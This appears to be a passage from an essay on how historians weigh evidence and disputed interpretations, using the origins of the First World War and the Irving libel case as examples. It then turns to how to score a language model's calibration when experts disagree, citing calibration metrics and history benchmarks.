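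Tucker's account applies Bayes' theorem, as physicists do when they judge whether a new particle exists. He developed it in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) and returned to it in *Historiographic Reasoning* (2025). In his view, historians mostly infer a common cause from what its effects share. They first ask whether several sources agree by coincidence or because their information has some common origin. They then trace how the information travelled, to find out whether the sources copied each other or colluded. Finally, they ask what the common origin was.

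Agreement on a detail is strong evidence at the first stage, even if the witnesses are unreliable. Tucker imagines an interviewer who asks two people for a seven-digit code. Both say they have forgotten it but agree to guess. The chance that two random guesses match is 1 in 10 million, though the interviewer should check that a matching number isn't a familiar one, such as a taxi firm's. On a yes-or-no question, two people who guess will agree half the time, and the chance that everyone guesses "yes" falls below 1% only when there are at least seven people.

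Detail from a single witness should lower confidence in the account, because a more specific story is less probable to begin with. Tucker thinks that intelligence services overlooked this with "Curveball", an Iraqi defector who described mobile weapons laboratories in detail. They found the detail convincing, although no independent witness had confirmed his account.

For the blank cheque, the first stage is easy, since two governments' telegrams would hardly describe the same promise by chance. At the second stage, historians can see that both writers took part in the talks, so neither depended on the other's report, and that each was informing colleagues who would act on the information. The third stage establishes that Germany made the promise, but not whether German leaders expected a short war in the Balkans or a European one, because the telegrams are compatible with either.

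What McCullagh calls explanatory power is close to the Bayesian probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and what he calls plausibility resembles the prior probability. But only the Bayesian account seems to require numbers, and historians rarely have numbers they could defend. For example, no one knows how often ageing ambassadors misreport emperors. Tucker accepts that historians don't quantify the reliability of their sources, but argues that they don't need to when the gap between the hypotheses is wide enough.

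The reply works for some claims and not for others. Suppose a group of historians put the prior probability of the German promise anywhere from 10% to 50%, and think the surviving evidence is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as probable if Germany made it as if it did not. Even the most sceptical of them ends up above 99%. Now suppose they give a prior of 25% to 50% to the claim that German leaders actively wanted a European war, and think the evidence is anywhere from half as probable to three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Their answers then range from 14% to 75%.

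So historians can most easily defend a probability when they least need to state it. For the claim about motive, "45%" alone would hide the range and the reasons for it. A historian may still have a probability in mind, but a reader learns more from knowing which documents support the claim and which count against it.

### Whether narrative adds its own meaning

Historians who get every fact right still have to turn the facts into an account. Hayden White argued in *Metahistory* (1973) and later essays that this step adds meaning that the evidence doesn't determine, and he called historical narratives "verbal fictions, the contents of which are as much invented as found". A list of events has no natural beginning, no natural end and no hero. Historians supply these by choosing a type of plot, such as romance, tragedy, comedy or satire. White pointed out that Jules Michelet told the French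 Revolution as a romance and Alexis de Tocqueville told it as a tragedy. He denied that this was because one of them knew more facts.

Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, replied in *In Defence of History* (1997) that historians do choose their questions and bring their own views to them, but the sources limit what they can honestly say. His test case is Auschwitz. He argues that the murders there were a tragedy in themselves, whatever anyone writes about them, and that nobody could truthfully present them as a comedy or a farce. If the facts can rule out a plot in that case, they can do so at least to some degree in others. White had already conceded part of this in 1992, writing that the facts would justify rejecting a comic account of Nazi crimes offered as literal truth.

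McCullagh argues in *What Do Historians Argue About?* (2004) that historians discover many particular facts independently of the interpretation they finally give, so those facts can show that an interpretation is mistaken or unfair. He is replying to sceptics, who often assume that historians pick their facts to suit an interpretation they already hold, which would leave nothing to test it against.

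This answers the charge that one story is as good as another. It doesn't refute White's narrower point, because an account made up entirely of true sentences can still steer readers by where it starts and what it leaves out. Checking each sentence against an answer key wouldn't reveal that. A reviewer of Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* also thinks that Tucker separates knowledge from interpretation too sharply, and that writing an account is part of how historians reason.

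### What professional standards ask

The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) asks historians to document their findings and be prepared to make their sources available. They should not misrepresent those sources or "omit evidence that runs counter to their own interpretation". Footnotes and bibliographies let other people retrace the argument and find its gaps.

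The Association says that every work of history has a point of view and doesn't ask historians to be neutral, but it rejects the idea that all interpretations are equally valid. It says historians should present competing interpretations fairly when they teach, and should be ready to explain the alternatives to their own view when they speak in public. It also expects them to care as much about defining the limits and uncertainties of their arguments as about persuading people.

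Historians convey confidence less formally than the IPCC, which uses a defined likelihood scale. They state some claims without qualification, introduce others with "the evidence suggests" or "I argue", and name the colleagues who disagree. This works well for readers who can follow the footnotes, but it gives a tester no common scale for comparing two historians' confidence.

### The origins of the First World War

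A question such as "Who caused the First World War?" combines several questions, and historians would answer some more confidently than others. It can be split into parts like any other mixed claim.

| Kind of claim | What a historian might write | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dated event | "Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914." | The declaration itself, and the records of many governments and newspapers |
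| Documented decision | "German leaders promised Austria-Hungary their support. They probably hoped that the war would stay local." | Matching telegrams for the promise; ambiguous sources for the hope |
| Causal weight | "I argue that German policy did more than Russian policy to bring about a general war. Others disagree." | The same documents, and a judgement about what would otherwise have happened |
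| Responsibility | "German leaders deserve most of the blame, because they knowingly risked a European war." | All of the above, and a view of what risks leaders may take |

Historians don't need to hedge about dated events. Those of every nationality agree on the order of the declarations of war, and if they were wrong, thousands of separate records would have to share the error. But the Association notes that historians sometimes disagree even about basic facts, as they might about the hour an official gave an order.

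Historians' agreement that Germany gave Austria-Hungary a "blank cheque" in July 1914, a promise of support against Serbia, is itself evidence that it did. Tucker argues that when a large and varied group of historians reaches the same conclusion without coercion, shared knowledge usually explains this better than shared bias. In the 1920s the German foreign ministry paid for research to refute the charge that Germany had caused the war, which encouraged German historians to deny the promise. Today German historians accept that Germany made it, as do French, British and Austrian historians.

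The dispute is mostly about what German leaders intended and how much their decisions mattered. The Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept responsibility, with its allies, for the damage the war caused. By the 1930s many people preferred to blame all the great powers, or the system of alliances. In 1961 the historian Fritz Fischer reopened the question with a book translated as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. Using government archives, he argued that German leaders wanted Austria-Hungary to fight Serbia and knowingly risked war with Russia and France, and so bore a substantial share of the responsibility.

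One of Fischer's main sources was the September Programme, a list of German war aims from 9 September 1914. It proposed taking territory and making Germany the dominant economy in central Europe. Fischer linked these aims to ambitions from before the war. His critics, led by Gerhard Ritter, objected that a list drawn up five weeks into the fighting can't show why Germany had gone to war. Ritter thought German leaders had misjudged the danger while trying to save their only dependable ally.

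In *War of Illusions* (1969) Fischer went further, arguing that German leaders had been preparing for a major war since a meeting in December 1912. An admiral wrote in his diary that the army's chief of staff told the meeting war was unavoidable and should come soon, but he added in the same entry that the meeting achieved almost nothing. Most historians have accepted that Germany took a grave risk in July 1914 but not that it had set a course for war in 1912. A careful writer would treat Fischer's two arguments separately, since the evidence for the one about July 1914 is much better.

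Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifted attention to other capitals. It opens with the murder of the Serbian king by his own officers in 1903, and gives Russia and France a large role. Clark emphasises that Russia began military preparations on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. He accepts that German and Austrian leaders were belligerent, but he thinks others were too, and that looking for one guilty party distorts the story.

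John Röhl, Annika Mombauer and others replied that Clark gave too little weight to Vienna and Berlin, where the first decisions for war were made. On 7 July, emboldened by German support, nearly all of Austria-Hungary's leading ministers favoured demands that Serbia would have to refuse. On this view, Russia was reacting to a danger that Austria-Hungary and Germany had created. Clark's defenders can answer that Russia could have reacted differently, and that mobilising its whole army made a general war much harder to avoid.

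Historians on both sides can cite the same document. In the early hours of 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg sent a telegram urging Vienna to accept mediation. This looks like the act of someone who had gambled on a local war and was now frightened, but Fischer read it as an attempt to make Russia look like the aggressor. A historian who mentions the telegram should give both readings, because neither is absurd and the choice between them affects the whole argument.

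New documents only partly explain why the debate has moved. Tucker separates revisions caused by new evidence from those caused by a change in values or in what seems significant. Fischer relied heavily on files that earlier historians had not used. Clark says that the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s made it harder to see Serbia merely as a victim of the great powers. Those wars are a good reason to look at Serbia again, but they don't make any claim about 1914 more probable.

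Historians can establish what leaders decided in 1914 more easily than how much each decision contributed to the war. The war might not have begun that August if the assassin in Sarajevo had missed, if Germany had refused its support, or if Russia had held back. All three were causes in the sense that the outcome depended on them, so this test doesn't show which was the most important. McCullagh maintains that causes differ objectively in how much they contributed, and his 1984 book discusses "the most significant cause" separately from ordinary causal claims. To compare two decisions, a historian has to estimate how much each raised the chance of a general war over what the same leaders might realistically have done instead. Archives can't confirm these estimates because they don't record how the alternatives would have turned out.

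Some of the disagreement disappears once the question is precise. Tucker observes that historians often fail to notice that their opponents are explaining something different. A historian asking why Austria-Hungary dared to attack Serbia will look first at Berlin, but one asking why that attack became a European war must also look at St Petersburg and Paris.

Assigning responsibility involves moral judgement. Two historians could agree that Germany hoped for a local war but accepted a one in three chance of a European one, and still disagree about whether that was worse than Russia's decision to mobilise. Clark describes the outbreak of war as "a tragedy, not a crime". White would have seen this as a choice of plot. The documents are relevant to that choice, since proof that one government had planned the war would make "tragedy" hard to defend, but they don't settle it. A historian can therefore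 take a firm position on responsibility while making clear that it depends on a moral standard.

### Where legitimate dispute ends

A British libel case shows what puts a writer outside this kind of debate. David Irving, who had written more than 30 books, mostly about the Second World War, sued Penguin Books and the American historian Deborah Lipstadt over her book *Denying the Holocaust*, which accused him of distorting evidence to suit his politics. Under English law, the defendants had to prove that their accusations were substantially true. Their main expert witness, Richard Evans, had worked with two researchers to trace Irving's claims back to their sources.

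As the judge, Gray had to decide whether Irving had treated the evidence as an honest historian would. He wrote in *Trial Judgement* (2000) that deciding what had happened under the Nazis was "a task for historians" and not his job. One example in court was a note of a telephone call on 30 November 1941, in which Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wrote that a transport of Jews from Berlin was not to be liquidated. Irving had presented it as proof that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general.

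The judge concluded that most of Irving's falsification was deliberate, partly because his errors all tended to excuse Hitler. Any historian can misread a note, but honest mistakes would be expected to harm Hitler's reputation as well as help it. If ten independent mistakes were each equally likely to do either, all ten would help it only about once in 1,000 cases. JTA's *Holocaust denier exposed as ‘marginal crank’* reported that the defendants had failed to prove some of Lipstadt's claims, but these were too minor to change the result.

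The court also considered the evidence for gas chambers at Auschwitz, because Irving denied that the Nazis had killed people in them. Gray acknowledged that the surviving building plans and letters gave little clear proof by themselves, and that some witnesses might have borrowed from others. But the different kinds of evidence supported each other. The Independent quoted his finding that "no objective fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" that the gas chambers existed and were used to kill Jews on a large scale. Historians can be this firm about a conclusion even when each kind of source has weaknesses.

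The limit concerns how historians treat evidence, so they can reach an unwelcome conclusion without crossing it. Tucker contrasts Holocaust deniers with Ernst Nolte, a German historian who portrayed Nazism as partly a response to Soviet communism. Tucker finds that interpretation morally objectionable and its causal argument weak. But Nolte didn't deny the evidence for the Holocaust, and other historians could argue with him about what it meant. Historians share no such evidence with a writer who falsifies documents. A model that presented "Irving's view" of the gas chambers as one side of a historical debate would misdescribe both the evidence and the nature of the disagreement.

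### What the norms ask of any writer

These standards can guide anyone who writes about a disputed part of the past, including a language model. The writer should first say exactly what is disputed, since "historians disagree about 1914" could wrongly suggest that they disagree about the blank cheque. Attributing each position to someone who holds it lets readers look up the argument. The writer should also state what evidence divides the two sides, and say which view is better supported when one is. The Association's statement explicitly supports treating competing views fairly. The duty to say which view is better supported comes more from McCullagh's and Tucker's accounts, in which evidence can heavily favour one hypothesis over another.

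A model that followed these norms might answer the question about 1914 like this:

Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, which encouraged Vienna to attack Serbia. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders knowingly risked a European war and bore much of the responsibility. Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility more widely, partly because Russia began preparing for war before Austria-Hungary declared it. Clark's critics reply that Russia was responding to a threat from Vienna and Berlin. There is strong evidence that Germany took a serious risk, but much weaker evidence for Fischer's later claim that it had been preparing to start a war since 1912.

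The answer contains no percentages and few hedging words, but the confidence it expresses varies from sentence to sentence. Readers can check it because it names the historians and the events they rely on. A model may, however, invent such details. Historians regard inventing evidence as one of the worst offences in their profession, and a made-up document misleads readers who try to find it, even if no one intended to deceive them. As with physical constants, a model that isn't sure of its memory should say so or look the document up.

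How much of the debate a model should include depends on what the user asks for. McCullagh thinks a one-sided interpretation is acceptable if it is credible and isn't presented as comprehensive. If a student asks for the best case for Fischer's thesis, the model can give it, provided it labels the answer as a case for one side. The same text would mislead someone who asks who caused the war, because they will expect a fair account of the whole question.

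## Scoring a model's confidence when experts disagree

Historians can judge whether one answer about the First World War treats the debate fairly, but comparing models on hundreds of disputed questions requires a score. Suppose a survey asks 100 specialists which of three readings of German policy in July 1914 they find most convincing. In this imaginary survey, 55 say German leaders knowingly risked a European war, 30 say they were no more responsible than other governments, and 15 say they had planned the war in advance. One model gives these readings probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and another gives them 55%, 30% and 15%.

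The tester could treat the most popular reading as the correct answer, or could compare the models' probabilities with the way the experts divided. Either way, the Brier score extends to three options by adding up the squared errors:

$$\sum_{k}(q_k - y_k)^2$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability the model gives to reading *k*. Under a majority key, $y_k$ is 1 for the most popular reading and 0 for the others. When the tester scores against the distribution, $y_k$ is the share of experts who chose reading *k*. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible).

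| Scored against | Model that answers 95, 3, 2% | Model that answers 55, 30, 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The majority view (100, 0, 0%) | 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02² ≈ 0.004 | 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.315 |
| The distribution (55, 30, 15%) | 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.13² ≈ 0.250 | 0 |

When the majority view is treated as the correct answer, the model whose answer leaves out the dispute scores almost perfectly, and the one that reports it accurately scores poorly. Training a model on this score would teach it to overstate its confidence. Scoring against the distribution of expert opinion reverses the ranking. The tester could also ask a question about the debate that has a checkable answer, such as how likely it is that more than half of specialists prefer the first reading.

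### The majority view as an answer key

An answer key based on the majority view does little harm when experts nearly agree. If they split 97% to 3%, a model that reports that split exactly has a squared error of only 0.0018. This error grows as experts disagree more, so it is largest for the claims where a model should express the most doubt.

The key also distorts expected calibration error (ECE). If experts divide 55, 30 and 15% on each of 100 questions, a model that reports this division has 55% confidence in its top answer, but that answer matches the key every time, so the model's ECE is 0.45. Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), using about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hypothetical program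 that always reported the exact division of votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

Baan and colleagues then applied a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. This cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer of its individual predictions closely matched the votes than before the correction.

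In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists. Between 2011 and 2026, the economists had voted on 885 propositions about matters such as trade and financial regulation, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and had usually rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The models voted on the same propositions and rated their confidence on the same scale. Gürdal and Torul counted a model's vote as correct if it matched the economists' most common vote, and treated a confidence of 8 as 80%.

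| | Average confidence | Matched the most common vote | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58% | 52% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% | 0.192 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 0.391 |

By this measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists. But an economist who is sure of a minority view counts as overconfident even if that view is correct. The most confident economists matched the leading vote less often than moderately confident ones did, and Gürdal and Torul suggest that many of the most confident were dissenters. They acknowledge that using the leading vote as the answer key conflates popularity with correctness when that vote has, say, only 40% support.

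The scores also depend on how close a match the tester requires. Economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time and the models only 0.1%, so a model often could not match the vote exactly where most economists felt strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the most common vote exactly on 59% of the propositions and came within one step of it on 97%. Its average confidence of 65% was therefore 6 points too high if only exact matches counted, and 32 points too low if votes one step away also counted. The prompt also left unclear whether "confidence" meant confidence in the vote itself or in matching other economists.

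Gürdal and Torul also measured how much each model's confidence fell as the economists' votes became more spread out, a measure that doesn't depend on the answer key. For each extra point of standard deviation on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 25 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by about 7. Grok 4.1 was nearly as confident when economists disagreed as when they agreed, which is a fault whichever side was right.

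### Scoring against the distribution of views

When the people who label data for language models disagree, developers have usually taken a majority vote and treated the other labels as noise. Barbara Plank, one of Baan's coauthors, argued in 2022 that much of this disagreement isn't error, and called it human label variation. If careful readers disagree about a sentence, a model should learn that they do. Baan and colleagues therefore use a new definition of calibration for such questions, under which a model should give each answer the probability that a randomly chosen person would choose it.

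They propose three measures, which respond differently to the model that answers 95, 3 and 2%:

- **Distribution error** is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.40 + 0.27 + 0.13) = 0.40.
- **Entropy error** compares how spread out the two sets of figures are. The experts' division has an entropy of 1.41 bits and the model's answer only 0.33, so the model is too decisive. A model that answered 15, 55 and 30% would have no entropy error, although it has the readings in the wrong order.
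- **The ranking score** looks only at the order, which this model gets right.

A small panel gives a rough estimate of how a whole profession divides. If a model reports the profession's division exactly, its expected squared error against a random panel of *n* experts is

$$\frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{n} = \frac{0.585}{n}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the profession that holds reading *k*. That comes to about 0.03 for 20 experts and 0.006 for 100. Twenty experts are enough to tell the two imaginary models apart, but not to rank two models whose answers differ by a few points.

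The same idea appears in work on whose values a model should reflect. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If asked about July 1914 a hundred times, such a model would defend the first reading about 55 times. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a student who asks once has a 15% chance of hearing only that Germany planned the war. The paper also describes Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents the range of reasonable views, and that is closer to what the student needs.

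*On the attribution of confidence* (2024) lists a model's answers to a repeated question among the usual evidence of its confidence, but these are also ambiguous when experts disagree. If 55 answers in 100 favour the first reading, the model may be unsure which reading is right, or it may be reproducing the mix of opinions in its training text. The tester has to say in the prompt which of these the figures should represent.

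Without special training, models reproduce the range of expert opinion badly. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer a philosophy survey as each person would. The philosophers' answers to a question had between 1.4 and 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers, partly because the models stereotyped specialists. In a large 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points. The comparison is imperfect, since the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions and the models ran with randomness turned off.

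A model can match experts' average opinion and still understate how much they disagree. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5, an older model, imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 100. The statements included "Electrons exist" and "General relativity is a true theory". The model's average ratings were typically within 9 points of the real ones. But the standard deviation of the physicists' ratings was about 15 points larger than the model's. The physicists' ratings often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the model's formed a neat hump.

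Training on survey data can restore some of the variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), about 3,000 examples of people's answers were enough to bring the diversity of four models' answers to within 10% of the human level on three large opinion surveys. Those surveys covered the public rather than experts, and a model's answers can be as diverse as people's without matching their opinions, as the model that answers 15, 55 and 30% shows. The training method also matters, since a small Llama model's answers became less varied after Shi and Haupt trained it to prefer philosophers' real answers to the opposite ones.

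Asking models from several companies is not a substitute for asking experts. In Gürdal and Torul's data, two models gave the same vote on 69% of propositions on average, while two economists did so on 39%. On the most contested third of the propositions, two models agreed 61% of the time and two economists 31%.

### From a headcount to a probability

A share of experts isn't the probability that their view is true. Suppose 100 experts choose between two readings that were equally plausible beforehand, and each has an independent 60% chance of choosing the correct one. If they divide 55 to 45, the odds in favour of the majority are

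$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{55-45} \approx 58$$

which is a probability of 98%. Now suppose the experts belong to five schools, and everyone in a school has the same teachers, relies on the same sources and reaches the same conclusion. Three schools with 55 members between them oppose two schools with 45. There are now only five independent judgements, and if each has a 60% chance of being correct, the probability is 60%. The same headcount can support near-certainty or very little, depending on how the experts came to agree.

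Supporters of the distribution method can reply that a model rarely has information about how independent the experts were, and that reporting their division at least doesn't invent certainty. If neither side is mistaken, there may also be no further fact for a probability to describe. These are good reasons to tell users how experts divide, but not to present that division as the model's confidence in a reading. A model that gives "55%" on this basis should state that the figure is the share of specialists who favor the reading.

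Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. Suppose 40 of the 100 specialists work mainly on July 1914 and divide 16, 18 and 6 over the three readings, while the other 60 divide 39, 12 and 9. A tester who surveyed only the 40 would get 40, 45 and 15%, with the second reading in the lead. Under a majority key, the error of the model that answers 95, 3 and 2% would rise from 0.004 to 1.84. If the tester scored against the distribution instead, the error of the model that answers 55, 30 and 15% would rise only from 0 to 0.045. Choosing the panel is a problem for both methods, but a small change in membership can reverse a majority key.

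Real expert panels also differ. All 15 models that Gürdal and Torul tested matched American economists more often than European ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 3.2 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul suggest that this is because training text contains more American commentary. A tester who surveyed only American economists would make the models look slightly better.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

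Experts may also misreport their views, for example to avoid offending colleagues. In 2004 the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check, which he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Someone who chooses answer *k* scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

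where $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of respondents who chose answer *j*, $y_j$ is this respondent's prediction of that share, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for *k*, and α is a positive weight. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when the prediction is exactly right.

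Suppose the historians' predictions for the three readings have geometric means of 64, 20 and 14%, and the actual shares are 55, 30 and 15%. Choosing the first reading scores ln(55/64) = −0.15, the second ln(30/20) = 0.41 and the third ln(15/14) = 0.07. This scoring favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds the second reading will expect it to be more common than other people expect, so they should expect it to get the best score.

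Prelec proved that answering honestly is a respondent's best strategy if everyone else does the same, but the proof needs several assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinion might divide, and update them by Bayes' theorem. Their opinions must be independent once the overall division is fixed, and people with different opinions must draw different conclusions about that division. The group must also be large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the percentage of respondents who hold each opinion. Historians trained in rival national traditions probably don't start with the same beliefs, and a narrow topic may have only a few dozen specialists.

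In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues used a similar idea to choose answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so picking the "surprisingly popular" answer gives the correct result.

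In the imaginary survey, the same rule would pick the second reading, which only 30% of the historians hold. This would make sense if those 30% knew of documents that the others had missed. But a view can also be surprisingly common because its supporters publish less. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-technology researchers, asked them about their colleagues' views as well as their own, because a few dominant voices or social media can distort researchers' impressions of what their field believes. The truth serum may help a tester collect honest opinions, but it can't establish which explanation of a war's causes is correct.

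### Scoring the model's report of the debate

Suppose the model that gave the first reading 95% also exaggerates its support, while the model that answered 55, 30 and 15% describes the debate more carefully. A tester asks both for their confidence in three claims about the survey:

| Claim | Correct? | Exaggerating model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of specialists prefer the first reading | Yes | 99% | 80% |
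| More than three quarters prefer it | No | 90% | 10% |
| At least a quarter prefer the second reading | Yes | 5% | 75% |
| Brier score | | 0.571 | 0.038 |

The exaggerating model scores better on the first claim, which is only about which side has the majority. Its exaggeration lowers its score on the other two, so a test of this kind must include claims about the size of each camp. With several hundred such claims from many debates, the tester can compute calibration and discrimination in the usual way and hold the model to the same standard as in physics, as supporters of the uniform view want.

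Few historical debates have been the subject of a survey of historians' views. A tester can instead ask the model who defends a reading and what evidence they cite. These answers can be checked. For example, anyone can look in Fritz Fischer's book to see whether he relied on the September Programme. This approach also fits historians' practice of attributing disputed views. Someone still has to write the answer key, though, and their choices can affect the scores. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tests models for historical revisionism using paired factual and revisionist accounts, but no professional historians helped to write or check them. The paper says to expect some bias in its choice of events and sources, and the accounts are published so that others can challenge them.

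Automated marking can introduce its own bias. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), examiners and language models marked essays from Thailand's bar exam. They gave similar average marks where the law was undisputed. Where it was disputed, the examiners split two to one, but the models didn't split the same way. If a model marks reports of a historical debate, a historian should check whether its marks favour one side.

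A model could score perfectly on this test by describing every school of thought accurately and still be poor at weighing the documents. Testing that skill requires specialists to assess the model's argument, and the tester should report how much their assessments differ.

### What tests on history have measured

Most published tests of models on history measure consistency or accuracy. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Some concerned facts, such as whether Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918, and others value judgements, such as whether the Treaty of Trianon was unjust to Hungarians. The models answered yes or no, then rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then wrote an essay.

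Models gave the same yes-or-no answer in all four runs 75% to 81% of the time, depending on the language. Some changed sides between languages, or answered "yes" and then gave a low rating. Answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the overall consensus on Transylvania's population, while answers in all four languages were nearly the same on the Romanian government's responsibility for crimes in the Holocaust. Models could not answer "It depends" to the yes-or-no prompt, so some of the changes may come from having to choose a side when the question needed a qualified answer.

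Cocu and colleagues asked for ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so a 7 doesn't mean a 70% probability. If they had asked for probabilities, inconsistent answers alone could have revealed bad calibration. Suppose a model gives a statement a 90% chance of being true when asked in Romanian and 10% when asked in Hungarian. Its average Brier score is (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 whether the statement is true or false, so a tester doesn't have to decide who is right about Transylvania. Answering 50% in both languages would have given the model a better score, 0.25.

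Different models can also make the same error. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, asked six models to rate temperatures from −3 to +3 using weather reports, mostly in German, from 1500 to 2000. Relative to climate historians' ratings, all six models' ratings drifted warmer as the reports became more recent, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Removing dates from the reports made almost no difference in the four models they retested. They measured error and didn't ask the models how confident they were, but their result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent support for a claim about the past.

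High exam marks may be a poor measure of interpretation. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, tested eight models on three years of Poland's school-leaving history exam. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 96.6%, while students averaged 44.1%. Yet six of the eight models failed every run of one question about the order of several sources. They relied on what the sources described and ignored who had written them and when, which is one of the first things a historian asks.

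The essay marks were even less informative. Some topics called for an argument against the statement in the question, but models often agreed with it. GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right way. Trzoss and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask the models how sure they were. A tester who used these marks to check confidence would find almost any level of confidence justified, because almost every essay passed.

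*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer as someone from a particular time and place would have. One of its 866 questions asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The prompt asks for the likely view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian who wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A passage from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay counts as a wrong answer. Historians may still disagree about Macaulay's importance, but Basu's book shows what Basu thought. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong writer or period, its score for composing such passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

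About 10% of the questions have several true answers, drawn from different passages or different members of a group. Underwood and colleagues used these to estimate how much good answers can vary. On the harder questions, a language model compared each answer with true and false ones, one pair at a time. The results determined partial credit, on a scale where a genuine period answer averages 90. For composed passages, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4. Anthropic's models weren't tested because they were used as the judges.

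Those grades measure the quality of answers. *Chronologic* measured confidence by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to true and false answers, which was possible only for models whose token probabilities were available. The seven models' Brier scores ranged from 0.157 to 0.163, and a model trained on pre-1931 text had the best score. Some modern models did worse than chance on certain tasks because they assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern prose than to right answers in Victorian prose. Their probabilities partly measure familiarity with a style, so they can't be taken as confidence in a claim about the past.

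None of these history tests asked a model how specialists divide over a disputed interpretation and how confident it was in its answer. The Romanian statements would be a good place to start. A tester could ask models in each language what share of historians in Romania and in Hungary accept each statement, then survey the historians to compare.

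## Stating technical facts that may have changed

To be calibrated on claims that can go out of date, a model has to allow for the time since it learned them. Its answer about the default type of a text column in pandas may already be out of date, while a model that has correctly learned that Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914 will stay right about that date.

### What a cutoff date means

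During training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a huge collection of text. When training ends, the parameters stop changing, so the information the model can draw on without outside help stops changing too. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in the collection.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each Claude model. The model's knowledge is most extensive up to the second date. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dates were July 2025 and January 2025, respectively. The most likely reason for such a gap is that people keep writing about a subject for years after it first appears. A software release from the month before the training cutoff may appear in the training text only as an announcement and a few forum posts, while the release it replaced appears in thousands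 of tutorials.

Newly collected training data also contains old text. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a source can effectively end at a very different date from the reported cutoff. It traced the difference to old pages in recent web crawls and to problems with removing duplicate texts.

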